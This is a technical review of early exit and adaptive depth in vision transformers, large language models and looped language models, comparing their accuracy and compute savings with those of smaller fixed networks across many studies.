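*ThinkingViT* (Hojjat, Haberer and colleagues, 2025) used DeiT-Small as one of its fixed baselines on ImageNet. DeiT-Small is a standard 12-layer vision transformer with six attention heads, which let each patch of the image draw on information from the others. DeiT-Tiny also has 12 layers, but it has three heads and half the width.

The researchers first built an ordinary early-exit network out of these parts. It had 24 layers, with three attention heads in each of the first 12 and six in each of the rest, and an exit in the middle. The middle exit reached 74.51% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for DeiT-Tiny at the same computation. The last layer reached only 78.08%, while DeiT-Small reached 79.9% with 21% less computation. Because the network was less accurate than DeiT-Small even when every image went through all 24 layers, adjusting the exit threshold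 is unlikely to close the gap.

Adding layers seems to be a poor way to enlarge a narrow transformer. DeiT-Tiny reached 72.20% accuracy with 12 layers, 77.35% with 24, 77.18% with 36 and 75.89% with 48. An early-exit network enlarged only by adding layers would soon stop gaining accuracy.

ThinkingViT increases its width instead of its depth. It runs an image through 12 layers using three of its six attention heads, and stops if the entropy of the prediction is low enough. Otherwise it runs the same 12 layers again with all six heads, starting from the image combined with the output of the first pass.

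*ProgResViT* (Hojjat, Haberer and Landsiedel, 2026) extended the design by giving the first pass a smaller copy of the image (192 × 192 pixels) than the second (240 × 240). It also added small learned multipliers that adjust the shared layers to each pass. The table gives computation in GMACs (billions of multiply-add operations).

| Network | Average GMACs per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
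| DeiT-Small, run to completion | 4.6 | 79.9% |
| 24 layers with a middle exit, run to completion | 5.85 | 78.08% |
| ThinkingViT, both passes for every image | 5.85 | 81.44% |
| ThinkingViT, with early exit | 2.72 | 79.99% |
| ProgResViT, both passes for every image | 6.27 | 82.21% |
| ProgResViT, with early exit, low budget | 2.39 | 79.82% |
| ProgResViT, with early exit, high accuracy | 4.47 | 82.18% |

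ThinkingViT matches DeiT-Small's accuracy with 41% less computation, and ProgResViT matches it with about 48% less. ProgResViT can also be 2.3 points more accurate than DeiT-Small with slightly less computation. These results are better evidence for the claim than the MSDNet results because the data set is harder, the fixed network is stronger, and the advantage holds at the small network's own accuracy.

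These networks save computation easily because, by the break-even formula, relatively few images need to stop early. ThinkingViT's first pass takes 1.25 GMACs and its full run takes 5.85, compared with 4.6 for DeiT-Small. It therefore uses less computation on average than DeiT-Small when more than (5.85 − 4.6) / (5.85 − 1.25), or 27%, of images stop after the first pass. For ProgResViT the share is 31%. A network with twice the smaller network's computation often needs two thirds or more. At 79.99% accuracy, 68% of images stopped after ThinkingViT's first pass.

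ThinkingViT's second pass takes 4.6 GMACs, the same as a full run of DeiT-Small, so it saves no computation by following the first pass. ThinkingViT therefore uses as much computation as a cascade of DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small. However, its second pass builds on the output of the first, which makes the final answer 1.5 points more accurate than DeiT-Small's. It also saves memory because both passes use the same weights.

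Some of ThinkingViT's advantage in this comparison may come from extra training, since it started from an already trained DeiT-Tiny and then trained for 300 passes through the data. The comparison also lacks a DeiT-Small with exits and a specialist of about 2.7 GMACs trained with the same recipe. One experiment with ProgResViT comes closer to a fair test. ProgResViT and two fixed transformers of the same type were trained for the same 100 passes through the data with DINO, a method that learns image features without labels. ProgResViT's features were better for classifying images than those of either fixed network.

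Early exit also helps less when most images are hard. Hojjat and colleagues tested ThinkingViT on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and on drawings and other artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. Its lead over competing networks shrank on these images because most of them needed the second pass.

Even on ordinary images, much of the second pass's computation is wasted. ThinkingViT's second pass changed about 10% of all ImageNet images from wrong to right and about 2% from right to wrong. Around 70% were right after both passes, and 16% were wrong after both. In ProgResViT, making the threshold stricter so that 100% of images continue instead of 50% adds 2.7 GMACs per image and only 0.3 points of accuracy. A small network trained to predict which images the second pass would correct beat entropy by at most 0.21 points when equal numbers of images continued.

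### Exits in depth and smaller parts of larger networks

Exits placed along the depth of an existing network have produced smaller or less certain gains. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference* (2017) reports that, on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with exits ran 8% faster for a one-point loss in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most likely) and 18% faster for a two-point loss. Stopping all images at the same layer gave speed-ups of 1% and 12%, so choosing a depth for each image helped, but choosing between separate networks helped more. The paper's explanation is that accuracy rises almost in proportion to running time inside a single network, while larger separate networks add less and less accuracy for their extra time. Running the last layers on easy images therefore wastes less time than running a second network on them.

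Crupi, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive AI*, added three exits to MobileNetV2, an earlier relative of MobileNetV3, and ran it on a chip that draws less than a tenth of a watt. They tested it on 5,000 images from 100 of the ImageNet classes. Early exit cut computation by 41% compared with running the same network to completion, and lost about one point of accuracy. For this question, it is more useful to compare early exit with always stopping at the third exit, which gets 77.8% of images right with 175 million multiply-add pairs. Early exit got 79.5% right with about 185 million. Sending a random 7% of images to the last layer and stopping the rest at the third exit would also use 185 million but get about 78.0% right, so the exit rule adds about 1.5 points.

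Crupi and colleagues write that 22% of images stopped at the third exit and 51% at the last, but those shares don't fit the study's average, since they would require at least 211 million operations per image. Swapping them gives an average of about 185 million, so they were probably reversed. The researchers planned separate networks for each exit's depth but report accuracies only for the exits of the shared network, so the third exit may be a weaker baseline than a separate network of the same depth.

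*RAViT* (Guidez, Duffner and Garcia, 2026) joins two or three small transformers, each processing the image at a higher resolution than the one before. Each transformer passes to the next only the single vector from which it makes its prediction. On CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, the combined network matched the accuracy of a plain vision transformer with about 70% of its FLOPs. The baseline is a full-sized transformer, which is easier to beat than a well-chosen smaller one. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also tried many combinations of depths for the two transformers and selected those that did well against the baseline, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

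Part of a large network can nevertheless be better than a separate network of the same size. In *Adaptive Depth Networks with Skippable Sub-Paths*, Kang and Lee (2023) divided each stage of a network (a group of layers that work at one resolution) into a part that always runs and a part that the network can skip. They trained the short version, which skips the optional parts, to reproduce the output of the full version. They then compared it with a network of the same depth and FLOPs that was trained on its own.

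| Network | Billions of FLOPs | Short version of the large network | Separate small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.58 | 76.1% | 75.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.22 | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.76 | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Swin-T | 2.34 | 78.0% | 77.4% |

The training method is essential. Without distillation from the full network or separate normalisation settings for the short version, the short ResNet-50 scored only 72.2%. Ordinary distillation did not help separate small ResNets, so the shared layers probably contribute too.

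This result weakens the argument that the layers of a large network must classify worse than a small network with the same computation. It does not carry over directly to early exit, because Kang and Lee choose one depth for a device and use it for every image. Their short version also skips layers in the middle of the network, not only at the end, so a hard image could not continue from where the short version finished. The network would have to go back to the first skipped layers and recompute almost everything after them, for a total of up to 6.7 billion FLOPs in ResNet-50 instead of 4.1 billion.

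## How much of a large language model's depth can be skipped

An image classifier with exits can stop early once per image. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and normally every token passes through every layer, so a 200-token answer gives 200 chances to stop early. If stopping early produces a wrong token, it can also change all the tokens after it.

### Stopping token by token

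Each layer of a language model adds its output to a vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the same matrix after layer 16 of 32 shows which token the model would choose if it stopped there. In token-level exit, the model outputs that token and skips the remaining layers if the choice passes the exit rule. The model starts the next token from the first layer and may stop at a different depth.

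Researchers call a token easy if the model's prediction for it settles well before the last layer, for example at the end of a stock phrase. Early exit saves a lot of computation only if most tokens in a text are easy.

In their work on CALM, Schuster and colleagues found that many tokens needed only a few of the decoder's layers. Their oracle stopped each token at the first layer whose top choice matched the last layer's. On news summaries it used an average of 1.53 of the decoder's eight layers, and its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, against 38.32 for the full model. It used even fewer layers for translation and question answering. The conditions favoured early exit, though, because the model was small, the researchers had trained every layer to predict the next token, and the encoder, which reads the article, always ran in full.

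Replacing a single token in a summary with a worse one lowered the score more when the replacement came earlier, because more text followed it. CALM can therefore start with a strict exit threshold and relax it as the text gets longer. A token that exits early also leaves gaps in the KV cache that later tokens read, a problem *River-LLM* (2026) tries to solve.

In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that much less of a larger model's depth could be skipped. They gave Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, a coding prompt and recorded the predicted token after every layer. Tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could have saved only 26% of the computation. The model needed all 32 layers to predict the seemingly easy "for" that opens a loop. For another token, it predicted "range" at layer 7, switched to something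 else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". These results come from a single prompt, but later measurements on more text gave similar results.

### Exits that only draft

LayerSkip is also a training method that makes early layers better at predicting. During training, it skips layers at random, later ones more often, so that the model relies less on the later layers. It also adds a loss at the intermediate layers. All layers share the model's one output matrix, because separate exit heads would add too many parameters. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) calculates that each head for OPT-2.7B would have 130 million parameters, so heads on all 32 layers would have more parameters than the 2.7-billion-parameter model itself.

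The recipe cut the perplexity of Llama2-7B's middle layer on Wikipedia text (roughly, the number of tokens the model is choosing between) from 1,900 to 8.12, against 4.3 at the last layer. It also raised the middle layer's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, from 31.5% to 43.8%, against 57.0% for the original full model. The middle layer still did poorly on open questions, answering 4% of NaturalQuestions correctly, while the full model answered 25%. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice tests are easier for early layers because the model has to get only one token right, from a few options, while mistakes in a longer answer compound.

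They therefore mostly used the early layers to write drafts. In self-speculative decoding, the first few layers write several tokens and the remaining layers check them all at once. The model keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token. The full Llama2-7B wrote 62.7 tokens per second when summarising news. With drafts from layer 8, it wrote 127.9, and the summaries were about as good. Stopping at layer 8 without checking raised the speed to 232.4 tokens per second, but the summary score fell from 0.079 to 0.012.

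Drafting saves time because a chip can check a group of tokens together faster than it can write them one by one. It does not save FLOPs, because every token in the answer still passes through every layer and the rejected drafts are extra work. Llama2-13B with drafting was faster than Llama2-7B without it (70.2 tokens per second against 62.7) and wrote better summaries. But the 7B model can draft too, and then it is nearly twice as fast as the 13B model. The small MSDNet likewise gained a lot from having exits.

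### Newer models leave less to skip

Wei, Du and colleagues measured how much depth current models can skip without any retraining, in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (March 2026). They define an early-exit adaptability score that rewards a layer for being early and for producing output like the last layer's. For an exit after layer ℓ of L, the share of layers skipped is w = (L − ℓ)/L. S is the cosine similarity between that layer's vocabulary scores and the last layer's, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The layer's score is

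A = S^α × w^(1 − α),

where α sets how much similarity counts, and the model's score is the average of A over all layers except the last. With α at 0.5, for example, an exit after layer 24 of 32 with a rescaled similarity of 0.81 gets √(0.81 × 0.25) = 0.45.

The possible range of scores is narrower than it looks. Suppose α is 0.5 and the rescaling turns similarities of −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.5 and 1. A 32-layer model would then score 0.67 if every layer matched the last one, and 0.47 if its intermediate layers had a similarity of zero. The published scores run from 0.35 to 0.59.

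Wei and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and HumanEval (programming). On MMLU and GSM8K, they also ran an oracle, which computes all the layers for each token, finds the first one whose vocabulary scores are similar enough to the last layer's, and outputs that layer's top token. For each model and test, they chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers with an accuracy loss of at most 5%.

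| Model | Adaptability score | MMLU accuracy, full model | MMLU accuracy, oracle | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.52 | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.47 | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
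| gpt-oss-20B | 0.59 | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama2-7B skipped an average of 1.5 layers per token on MMLU, and Llama3-8B skipped about one layer every 17 tokens. The score does not predict these results well. Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama2-7B but skipped about a fiftieth as many layers on MMLU. With 100 prompts, a 5-point loss is five answers, so chance affects which threshold qualifies. Qwen2-7B got 24% on a four-option test, about what guessing would get, so we can learn little from its row.

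The researchers conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit, and that more pretraining and instruction tuning also make a model less suited to it. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less like the last layer as training went on. Similarly, when Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of text, the perplexity of its middle layer rose sharply unless they included the early-exit loss. The trend across generations is less regular. Llama's score fell from 0.52 to 0.46 between the second and third generations and has stayed near 0.46 since, but Qwen's rose from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.51 over its last three generations.

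Larger models usually scored higher, and Wei and colleagues still consider early exit promising for dense models with more than 20 billion parameters. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them. They rate dense models as better suited to early exit, based on one model of each type, but the highest score in their table belongs to gpt-oss-20B, a mixture-of-experts model.

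The score compares each model's intermediate layers with its own last layer. It does not measure accuracy on a task or account for the computation other models use, so a higher score does not mean that a model needs less computation to reach the same accuracy.

### Why other measurements find more to skip

The figures from Wei and colleagues are far below those from other studies, even for the same model. *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (Shan, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used an oracle like CALM's, which exits as soon as the top token matches the last layer's. On translation, summarisation and question answering, the chat version of Llama2-7B needed an average of 21 to 23 of its 32 layers, and Llama2-13B needed 23 to 26 of its 40, so the oracle skipped 27% to 35% of the smaller model and 36% to 41% of the larger one.

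Much of the difference probably comes from how the two oracles decide when to exit. A layer can already rank the right token first while thousands of scores for irrelevant tokens are still changing, and the similarity rule would not yet allow an exit. Wei and colleagues present their oracle as an upper bound on conventional early exit, but it bounds only rules based on that similarity. The top-token oracle overstates what any usable rule could save, because it requires the final answer in advance. Shan and colleagues also ran the full model for every token, so mistakes and gaps in the KV cache could not build up. When they let tokens actually exit early, long texts tended to become repetitive.

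The other difference is training. Wei and colleagues apply the output matrix directly to intermediate layers, although it was trained only on the last one. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, measured how much this matters halfway up a 24-layer model. When he applied the output matrix directly to the middle layer, at most 1.4% of the resulting tokens were ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. After he trained a single matrix to translate the layer's state for the output matrix, without changing the model, the share rose to between 61% and 78%. Replacing the translation matrix with a small neural network added less than one percentage point, so the remaining errors seem to come from computation the model has not yet done by that layer.

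Training the whole model helps further. In Wei and colleagues' table of scores, the LayerSkip version of Llama3-8B gets 0.54 and the ordinary version gets 0.46. *EE-LLM* (2023) describes a system for training language models with exits at large scale, and its 7B model scores 0.56. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) pretrains models while randomly skipping layers, then freezes them and adds trained exit layers using Balcony, a method Jamialahmadi and colleagues published in 2025. Models that had skipped layers in pretraining predicted better at every exit, even after the exit layers had been trained.

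As with image classifiers, training the whole model for early exit can make its final answers worse. When Elhoushi and colleagues continued training Llama3-8B on 419 billion tokens with their recipe, its last-layer accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, and the middle layer still reached only 38.1%. The same recipe had lowered Llama2's scores by at most three points. They suspect that Llama3's much longer pretraining left its early layers too far from producing a usable prediction. Shan and colleagues found that joint training makes neighbouring layers more similar, which helps exit rules find a good place to stop, but it lowered the accuracy of the full models they tested.

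Language models can skip more of their layers when they classify whole texts than when they write. Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference*, added a small classifier to every layer of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They fed in each review one sentence at a time and used more layers with each sentence. On the simpler tasks, this took 1.4 to 2.3 times fewer operations than reading the whole review and stopping at the best single layer. But such a task needs only one answer per text, so a much smaller classifier might do it just as well.

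### Setting the threshold from a deployment's own questions

A support assistant receives complaints and a coding tool receives code, so the share of easy tokens should differ between them. Kaplan tested this with seven kinds of prompt, sixty of each, on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. He froze the models and trained one exit on each. For each kind of prompt, he looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the tokens that exited early were among those the full model might plausibly have chosen. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B with its exit at layer 14 of 28. The lowest threshold that meets this standard for all seven kinds is 0.98.

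| Prompts | Threshold set for this kind | Tokens exiting at 0.98 | Tokens exiting at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.30 | 50.4% | 96.4% |
| Extracting facts from a passage | 0.62 | 30.0% | 66.9% |
| Customer-service replies | 0.70 | 21.8% | 56.8% |
| Explanations in English | 0.89 | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| Python functions | 0.93 | 18.2% | 29.3% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 0.98 | 7.6% | 7.6% |

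The Chinese prompts asked for the same explanations as the English ones, so the difference came from the language. Training a separate exit for each kind of prompt gained only about two points over training one exit on all of them, so most of the benefit came from adjusting a single number.

Kaplan set the thresholds using token-level agreement with the full model, which turned out to be a misleading measure. At full depth, each of the three models solved all sixty of his new arithmetic problems. With an exit at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Raising the threshold to 0.85 increased these to 11, 34 and 40. Yet at 0.7, arithmetic had the highest token-level agreement of all seven kinds of prompt on the 7B model. Only about five of the roughly 200 tokens in an answer carry the result, so errors in those five hardly change the average. The same thing could happen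 with a wrong date or name in an explanation, where nobody is checking. Studies that report only agreement with the full model may therefore overstate how much depth a model can safely skip.

On Qwen2.5-7B, Kaplan estimated modest speed-ups of 1.13 to 1.38 times at a confidence threshold of 0.85. Scoring the whole vocabulary at the exit takes as much computation as 2.4 layers of that model. In the 0.5B model it takes as much as 9.2 layers, because the layers are narrower but the vocabulary is the same size. His estimates match a count that includes this step once per token, but a token that fails the confidence test needs it again at the last layer. Including both steps lowers the speed-up from 1.38 to about 1.33 for arithmetic, and from 1.14 to about 1.07 for English explanations. Timings on a laptop agreed with his estimates, but in those runs he fixed the exit rates instead of computing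 confidence for each token.

### What a larger model does with its added layers

Early exit works best if a large model's added layers matter only for hard tokens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a different pattern.

The experiments mostly used Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than layers in the first half. Skipping a second-half layer had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the model's later tokens. But these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for the token the model was currently choosing. They seem to gradually adjust the probabilities of the next token. Exiting early should therefore have little effect on later tokens, but skipping these adjustments can change the answer for the token that exits.

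Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more depth. They measured how much influence the later layers had, using 20 examples from each difficulty level of a mathematics test and questions that take different numbers of reasoning steps. The influence did not grow with difficulty. This is discouraging for early exit, but it does not rule out differences between tokens in the same text, which appear in the top-token oracle results.

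The most relevant experiment used linear maps to predict the state at each layer of Qwen2.5-14B from the state at each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a separately trained model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the large model resembled the middle of the small one. The researchers conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one than a model that does new kinds of computation. If so, stopping the large model halfway gives roughly the state of the small model halfway through its own layers, but early exit needs something close to the small model's final state. Neither model had trained exits, and training with exits could change the layer at which the large model finishes its predictions.

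### The comparison with a smaller sibling

Model families usually come in several sizes, so the alternative to a large model with early exit is a smaller model from the same family, run in full. If the large model takes k times as much computation per token as the smaller one, it has to skip more than 1 − 1/k of that computation to use less than the smaller model.

| Large model's computation relative to its sibling | Share it must skip |
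|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |

The largest reduction in computation that Wei and colleagues found for MMLU, 7.26%, would only let a model match a sibling that uses 93% as much computation, and no family has sizes that close together. The exit test also adds computation, which makes the target harder to reach. In Kaplan's units, Qwen2.5-7B takes 30.4 layers' worth of computation per token, counting the vocabulary reading, so a sibling that uses half as much would take 15.2. An exit at layer 14 takes 16.4 with its own reading, so the model could not match such a sibling even if every token exited there. With an exit at layer 9, 82% of tokens would have to exit there, but 44% did at a threshold of 0.85.

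The results of Shan and colleagues allow a rough comparison of Llama2-13B with Llama2-7B. The 13B model must average at most about 21.5 of its 40 layers to use no more computation than the full 7B model. With a top-token oracle, it averaged 23.5 to 25.5 layers, or roughly 10% to 20% more computation than the 7B model. For that extra computation, it scored one point higher on translation and no better on summarisation or question answering. A usable rule with trained exits might skip more layers, because it would only have to match the 7B model's quality rather than reproduce the 13B model's output exactly.

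Elhoushi and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B with their early-exit recipe, then tested both. Half of Llama2-13B's layers take about as much computation as all of Llama2-7B's, so the table compares the 13B model at half depth with the ordinary 7B model.

| Test | Llama2-13B, stopped at layer 20 | Llama2-7B, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 44.7% | 44.7% |
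| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| HellaSwag | 46.8% | 57.0% |
| ARC, easy questions | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | 11.4% | 58.5% |

The larger model scores clearly higher on MMLU, even without the recipe, when it reaches 49.2% at layer 20. It scores lower on most of the other tests, and much lower on open questions. Every token stopped at the same layer, so these figures show the accuracy available at a fixed layer, not what a rule that chose a layer for each token could achieve. A rule that sent some tokens to layer 40 and offset the extra computation with exits before layer 20 would do better on the hard tokens, but the earlier exits would be even less accurate than layer 20.

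The comparison was more lopsided in Kaplan's arithmetic test. Qwen2.5-7B with an early exit at a threshold of 0.85 saved about a quarter of its computation and solved 34 of 60 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B, running all its layers, solved all 60 with about a fifth of the larger model's computation. This is unfair to the larger model because the problems were too easy to show any advantage it has. But the exit rule also seemed to work best on arithmetic prompts, and for those an engineer would do much better to switch to the small model.

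No study appears to have compared an early-exit language model with a smaller model from the same family at equal average FLOPs, as Mofakhami and colleagues did for image classifiers. Schuster and colleagues compared CALM with stopping every token at the same layer, and Elhoushi and colleagues compared each LayerSkip model with its own full version. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) reports the FLOPs saved as a percentage of each model's own full pass. EE-LLM and Balcony do not seem to include the comparison either. This comparison would require two models, such as Llama2-13B and Llama2-7B, both trained with exits, and tasks with long answers that can be marked right or wrong.

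## Looped models, where depth can grow without adding parameters

A large language model and a smaller one differ in width, number of parameters and often training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of depth. A looped model avoids most of these differences because it applies one block of layers several times, so it can get deeper by running the block again with the same weights. One copy can run up to eight iterations and stop early on easy tokens, while another copy, a specialist, always runs three. The two copies have the same layers and number of parameters, can train on the same text, and can use the same average computation. Any advantage of the early-exit copy must come from having extra depth available and varying how much each token gets.

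Looping also avoids two problems with early exit in ordinary language models. A looped model needs no separate exit heads, because every iteration ends at the same point in the same block and the same output layers work after three iterations or eight. Every token also passes through all the looped model's weights at least once, whereas a token that exits halfway through an ordinary model never reaches the weights in the second half.

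### Halting heads

A looped model usually has three parts. The prelude, a few ordinary layers, processes each token once. The core is the block that repeats, and the coda turns the final state into scores for the next token. After each iteration of the core, a small layer called the halting head reads the token's state and outputs a number λₜ between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the token stops at iteration t if it has not stopped before. The probability that it stops at exactly iteration t is therefore

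pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last iteration the model may run, called the cap, gets whatever probability is left.

*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, an October 2026 study by Wu, Heo and Tan, gives an example token that stops after one iteration with probability 0.33 and after two with probability 0.15. The token continues past the first iteration with probability 0.67, so the head's output at the second was about 0.22 (0.67 × 0.22 ≈ 0.15). The head's predicted average for this token, found by multiplying each iteration number by its probability and adding the results, is 3.7 iterations out of a possible eight.

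The standard exit rule keeps a running total of the exit probabilities across iterations and stops processing a token once the total reaches a threshold, such as 90%. A lower threshold makes tokens exit earlier.

### What Ouro gains from stopping early

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 48, and each runs its whole stack up to four times. The researchers started with eight loops but cut this to four when training became unstable.

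Zhu and colleagues trained the halting head, which they call an exit gate, in two stages. During pretraining, they scored the prediction after every loop and weighted each loop's loss by the probability that the token stops there. Without a correction, this objective pushes every token to the last loop. Later loops usually predict slightly better, so the gate gives them more probability, which gives them more training and improves them further. They therefore added a term that rewards spreading the probability over the loops. In the second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop would cut the token's loss by more than 0.005.

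When every question got the same number of loops, the smaller Ouro answered 41.2% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly after one loop, 60.4% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. With the fully trained gate, it reached about 66% using 2.5 loops on average. With the gate from pretraining alone, it reached about 64%. An untrained rule that stops when the state changes little between loops came within one or two percentage points of the best gate.

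Running a random half of the questions for two loops and the rest for three would also average 2.5 loops and would score about 63.6%, so the gate from pretraining is barely better than random assignment. Random assignment would need to average about 2.9 loops to reach 66%, so the fully trained gate saved roughly 13% of the loops.

Zhu and colleagues also compare Ouro with ordinary models by number of parameters rather than computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro beat the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on GSM8K mathematics problems (78.9% against 72.9%), though not on MMLU. However, Ouro uses most of its weights four times per token, so it needs about 5 billion multiply-add pairs per token, against about 4 billion for Qwen3. At 2.5 loops it would need about 3 billion, the same as Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 65.6% on MMLU. By this rough count, Ouro with early exit does about as well on MMLU as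 an ordinary model that uses the same computation, although Qwen2.5-3B was trained on more than twice as much text.

Ouro's released code doesn't save any of this computation. Pagadala read the code for the November 2026 study *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* and found that it runs all four loops for every token, then uses the exit rule to choose which loop's state to read. The average of 2.5 loops is therefore what a different implementation could have achieved by stopping at the chosen loop.

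### Why heads that predict four iterations run eight

Wu and colleagues pretrained more than 100 looped models to measure the computation a model runs with its exit rule active. The models came in four sizes, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and nearly all were capped at eight iterations. The baseline is a looped model of the same size without a halting head, trained with a random number of iterations and then run with a fixed number for every token. They compare the models by bits per byte (lower is better) on text that none of the models trained on.

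During training, their first kind of halting model, like some published ones, averages a token's states from all eight iterations, weighting each by its stopping probability. The training loss depends only on the prediction made from that average. This kind of model has the heads mentioned earlier, which predicted fewer than four iterations while the tokens ran almost eight under a 90% threshold.

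The example token has an average of 3.7 iterations, but 18% of its probability lies on the eighth. After seven iterations the running total is only 82%, below the 90% needed to stop, so the token runs all eight. Any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last iteration runs to the cap, however low its average. During training, a penalty pulled the stopping probabilities towards a distribution that favours early iterations. A head that matched this distribution exactly would have stopped at the sixth iteration, so the heads learned to put more probability on late iterations than the distribution does.

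Lowering the threshold makes tokens stop earlier but makes predictions much worse. At 370 million parameters, a threshold of 50% cut the average to 3.0 iterations and made the model 0.17 bits per byte worse than the baseline run for the same number of iterations. Once the mixture-trained models saved more than about one iteration, the baseline was better at every size. Choosing each token's stopping point at random according to its probabilities does make the average number of iterations match the prediction, but it worsens predictions by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the gap between the study's smallest and largest models.

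Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training loss. An early exit predicts from the states computed so far, but the loss in mixture training never includes such predictions. When they ran all eight iterations but gave the coda only the last state instead of the full average, the mixture-trained models did worse by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte.

Adaptive Computation Time, an older method that Alex Graves proposed in 2016, adds a small penalty for each iteration the model runs. Wu and colleagues tried seven penalty sizes on the 140-million-parameter model. With the two smallest, nearly every token ran all eight iterations, and with the three largest, nearly every token stopped after one or two. Only the other two produced a real spread of depths, and in both cases the baseline caught up once the model had saved about 1.5 iterations.

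### Scoring every iteration

The alternative is to score the prediction after each iteration separately, weighted by the probability of stopping there, as Ouro's pretraining does. This makes every iteration a usable exit, but it wasn't enough by itself to keep the number of iterations low. With a weak penalty, the 370-million-parameter model still ran more than six iterations even when the rule stopped each token once its cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. The weighting mainly trains the iterations to which the head already assigns a high stopping probability, and the average number of iterations the head predicted rose steadily during training, as Zhu and colleagues had warned.

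A penalty ten times stronger kept enough probability on the early iterations to train them well. When every token stopped after one iteration, the 140-million-parameter model went from about 0.3 bits per byte behind the baseline to about 0.06 ahead. The stronger penalty did not help the mixture-trained models.

The table shows the models trained with both corrections, using a threshold of 30%. Because the threshold is low, tokens run fewer iterations than the head predicts. In a batch, 32 sequences produce their next tokens together, and computation continues until the last of the 32 tokens has stopped. The lead is the advantage over the baseline, in bits per byte, when the baseline runs the number of iterations in the column heading.

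| Parameters | Iterations predicted | Iterations run | Iterations paid for in a batch of 32 | Lead at iterations run | Lead at iterations paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 4.33 | 3.11 | 4.71 | 0.0205 | 0.0004 |
| 370 million | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 | 0.0219 | 0.0010 |
| 770 million | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 | 0.0246 | 0.0030 |

The lead nearly disappears when all the computation used by a batch is counted. At 370 million parameters, generating 32 sequences together with early exit was about 1.6 times as fast as running all eight iterations. Running the same weights at a fixed depth equal to the average would have been about 2.3 times as fast. The remaining lead grows with model size, reaching about 9% more throughput at equal quality at 770 million parameters. Larger models might gain more, but Wu and colleagues did not train this kind of model above that size.

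Generating one sequence at a time avoids the wait, but a token that stops after three iterations leaves the KV cache without the keys and values for iterations four to eight that later tokens need. With those entries missing, the 370-million-parameter model was 0.035 bits per byte worse than the baseline. Filling the gaps with the token's last computed entries restored the model's lead over the baseline, at 0.020 bits per byte, and added no measurable time.

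### How much of the lead comes from choosing depths

A model can beat the baseline because it gives each token a suitable depth, or because it is good at shallow depths. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects with the swapping test described earlier, which reduced the 140-million-parameter model's lead of 0.0205 by 0.008, or about two fifths.

Much of the rest came from a weak baseline. Only about 4% of the baseline's training sequences ran for three iterations or fewer, the range in which the adaptive model operates. When Wu and colleagues retrained the baseline with about 43% of sequences in that range, the adaptive model's lead fell from 0.0205 to 0.0064.

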